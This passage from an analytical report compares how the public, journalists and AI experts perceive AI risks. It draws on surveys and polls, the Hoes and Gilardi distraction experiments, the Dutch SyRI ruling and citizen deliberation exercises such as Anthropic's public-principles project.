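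Challengers can also avoid the scientific argument by going to court. The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to combine records from many agencies and pick out people who might be committing welfare fraud. Civil rights groups, a trade union federation and two well-known writers challenged it, and in February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind it violated the right to private life. The claimants did not have to show that SyRI had wrongly accused anyone. The party with the records usually has the advantage, but here the government had refused to disclose how the system calculated risk, and the judges counted that against it. The challenge worked because Europeans have a legal right to privacy, whereas nobody has a comparable right against a forecast catastrophe.

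### Whose terms reach the press

In *AI and cybersecurity*, Vulpe, Rughiniș and colleagues used Beck's theory to study coverage of these topics in the American technology magazine *WIRED*. They found that the articles mostly treated the dangers as problems experts could solve, and often left out ordinary people and voices from outside the West. One recurring theme was making individuals responsible for risk, which is one of Lau's strategies. A magazine for technology enthusiasts is not typical of the press, but a 2018 study by Oxford's Reuters Institute found something similar in British news. Nearly 60 per cent of the articles on AI were about the industry's products and announcements, and about a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

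People describe risks in other terms when they talk among themselves. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) cites Kendall Roundtree's 2024 analysis of Quora and Reddit posts, which found that the main worries included jobs and AI in health care.

Journalists also disagree with the industry and with each other. In 2023, when company leaders were warning of extinction, an editorial in the journal *Nature* called such talk "fearmongering", and the *Washington Post* quoted critics who compared it to a religion. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) quotes both as examples of influential publications that wanted to push the subject aside. On this evidence, corporate sources have an advantage in the press, but they cannot dictate which dangers journalists take seriously.

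### Do extinction stories crowd out other worries?

The *Nature* editorial assumed that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI is already causing, a view many ethics researchers share. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The experiments took place in February 2024 (3,000 Americans), May (1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons) and June (4,800 Americans). Some participants read five headlines and short introductions about existential threats, some read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and some read about benefits. A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated different outcomes of AI.

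The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the average rating, compared with the control group. The first result comes from whichever earlier experiment included the question.

| What participants rated | First result | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
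| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they also adjusted their P values for the number of tests. After the adjustment, only the two effects on existential harm and the first one on immediate harm (+0.18) were significant. The fall of 0.42 is the only result that supports the distraction theory. Its adjusted P value was 0.051, just short of significance, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Participants in all groups thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to cause it.

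This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs, at least for a few minutes afterwards. But participants can give both kinds of harm a high rating, while governments and funders have limited money and staff to divide between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention. Large-scale discrimination was dropped from the European code of practice's list of named risks during drafting, and a survey of newspaper readers could not show whether talk of catastrophe was the reason.

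### What publics and experts fear

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, published in April 2025, provides the most direct comparison of public and expert views. In 2024, Pew asked more than 5,000 American adults and more than 1,000 U.S. residents who had published on AI the same questions.

| | US public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | 51% | 15% |
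| Highly concerned about lost jobs | 56% | 25% |
| Highly concerned about less human connection | 57% | 37% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
| Highly concerned about bias | 55% | 55% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | 59% | 55% |
| Expect AI to harm them more than benefit them | 43% | 15% |

The two groups are close on bias, false information and distrust of companies, but far apart on jobs. The specific concerns that Pew reported don't include extinction or loss of control, so these figures cannot show which group worries more about them.

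Open questions avoid that problem. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) reports a June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults, of whom 57 per cent rated AI's risks to society as high. When Pew asked these people for their main reason, 27 per cent mentioned the loss of human skills and connections, 18 per cent false information and 17 per cent the difficulty of controlling AI. That last group is about a tenth of all adults. Not all of them meant runaway machines, since the example Pew printed came from a man who thought regulation would be too slow.

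Researchers at University College London asked AI researchers in more than 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Karanam) reports that 3.4 per cent of the 3,718 answers named existential risk, far fewer than malicious use (10.6 per cent) or misinformation (8.8 per cent). The figure is low partly because the team counted "alignment and control", "advanced AI" and "disempowerment" separately. Adding these could bring the share to about 10 per cent, or less if some answers fell under several headings. The figure also leaves out people whose second greatest worry is extinction, because the question covered only their greatest. By contrast, when Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, gave 111 AI experts the statement that technical researchers "should be concerned about catastrophic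 risks", 78 per cent agreed, although people can easily agree with that statement without ranking such risks as their own greatest worry.

Polls of the public about extinction vary in the same way. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 Americans to choose from a list of possible causes, while the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, surveyed about 300 people without giving them a list. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reported on a poll of 3,008 registered voters.

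| Who asked | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov | Which of 11 listed dangers are most likely to cause human extinction? (up to three) | 16% chose AI or robots |
| Existential Risk Observatory | Which three events could cause extinction within 100 years? | 24% named AI |
| Jain | Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | 27% thought so |
| YouGov | Are you concerned that a technology will end the human race? | 41% were concerned |

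The first two questions make people compare AI with other dangers, while the last covers every technology and asks only about concern. In the first poll, 3 per cent also chose a zombie apocalypse, so a few answers were probably jokes. Even the word "AI" can mislead. *What Do People Really Think About AI?* compares two seemingly contradictory polls from 2025. Americans were almost evenly split when Ipsos asked about "products and services" that use AI, but far more were concerned than excited when Pew asked about AI in daily life. People may have been thinking of a useful app when they answered Ipsos and a changed society when they answered Pew.

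Jain's poll also suggests why public fear has had limited political effect. Only 6 per cent of voters put AI among their two most important issues. About 2 per cent of all voters thought extinction likely and chose AI, while another quarter thought extinction likely but did not choose it. So roughly one in 14 of those who expected extinction chose AI, hardly a higher share than among everyone else.

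*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) uses survey data from five countries to argue that campaigners should talk about jobs, relationships and mental health instead of catastrophe, in the hope that pressure over everyday harms will lead to rules that also reduce the larger risks. This may well attract more people, but campaigners who mainly fear extinction would have to win support using someone else's definition of the danger. A law on chatbots and teenagers might satisfy their new supporters but do nothing about engineered viruses. The sponsors of the bill to ban superintelligence named the larger danger openly, and the bill has not passed.

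### When citizens deliberate

Polls record what people think before they have heard much about a subject. In organised deliberation, a group of citizens hears evidence, questions experts and then makes recommendations. This process can affect the rules if it is well timed. In 1987 a panel of Danish citizens discussed gene technology at a conference run by a body that parliament had set up for such purposes. Parliament afterwards excluded the genetic engineering of animals from a national research programme.

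Belgium tried something similar with AI while it held the presidency of the EU's Council of Ministers. Between February and April 2024, 60 randomly selected residents met over three weekends and drew up recommendations for the EU's priorities for the next five years. But negotiators had already agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, so the panel came too late to influence the Act's list of high-risk uses.

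An exercise by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an American non-profit, did change a rule. In 2023 they asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results. Only about half of the public's principles overlapped with the company's own, and the experimental model showed less social bias than one trained on the company's list. In 2024 Anthropic added a principle on respect for disability rights to the list it used for Claude 3. The participants voted online without discussing the proposals, so the exercise was closer to a poll than to the Danish conference. They had no say over dangerous capabilities or the thresholds for them, and Anthropic chose which of their ideas to keep.

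AI researchers don't seem very troubled by the public's absence. In the London survey, about 200 were most worried that people misunderstand AI, while only a handful were most worried that developers deploy it without asking the public.

### Should publics set the terms?

Public judgement of risk can go wrong. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield, a British doctor, published a study of 12 children and suggested a link between autism and the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. Newspapers repeated the story for years. The share of English two-year-olds who had the vaccine fell from about 92 to 80 per cent, and measles returned. To a worried parent, Wakefield looked much like Hanna-Attisha, since both were qualified doctors who contradicted officials on behalf of children. When others checked their work, Michigan's own data confirmed the rise in lead, but much larger studies found no link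 between the vaccine and autism. Counter-expertise improves a definition only if somebody independent can repeat the test, which is often impossible when the test depends on an AI company's internal records.

Unfamiliarity may not explain why people fear AI. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of American adults who use chatbots had risen from 33 to 49 per cent since 2024, yet 63 per cent thought AI was advancing too quickly. Younger adults use ChatGPT far more than older ones, but those under 30 were the most likely to expect AI to harm society. According to *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), an earlier study found that people who knew more about ChatGPT saw greater risks in it, while those who had used it tended to recognise its benefits. However, using a chatbot for everyday tasks such as writing letters does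 not teach people whether it could help to make a virus.

Experts misjudge unfamiliar dangers too, as the forecasters did in the biology trial with novices. In Pew's survey, 76 per cent of the experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24 per cent of the public. Experts may therefore have less to lose, which could explain part of the gap in concern about jobs. Pew's question about concern combines how many jobs people expect to disappear with how bad they think that would be. Asking about these separately would show whether the public expects different job losses or expects the same losses but considers them worse. Experts on AI and employment should have more say over the forecast, but they have no special authority to decide how much a lost job matters.
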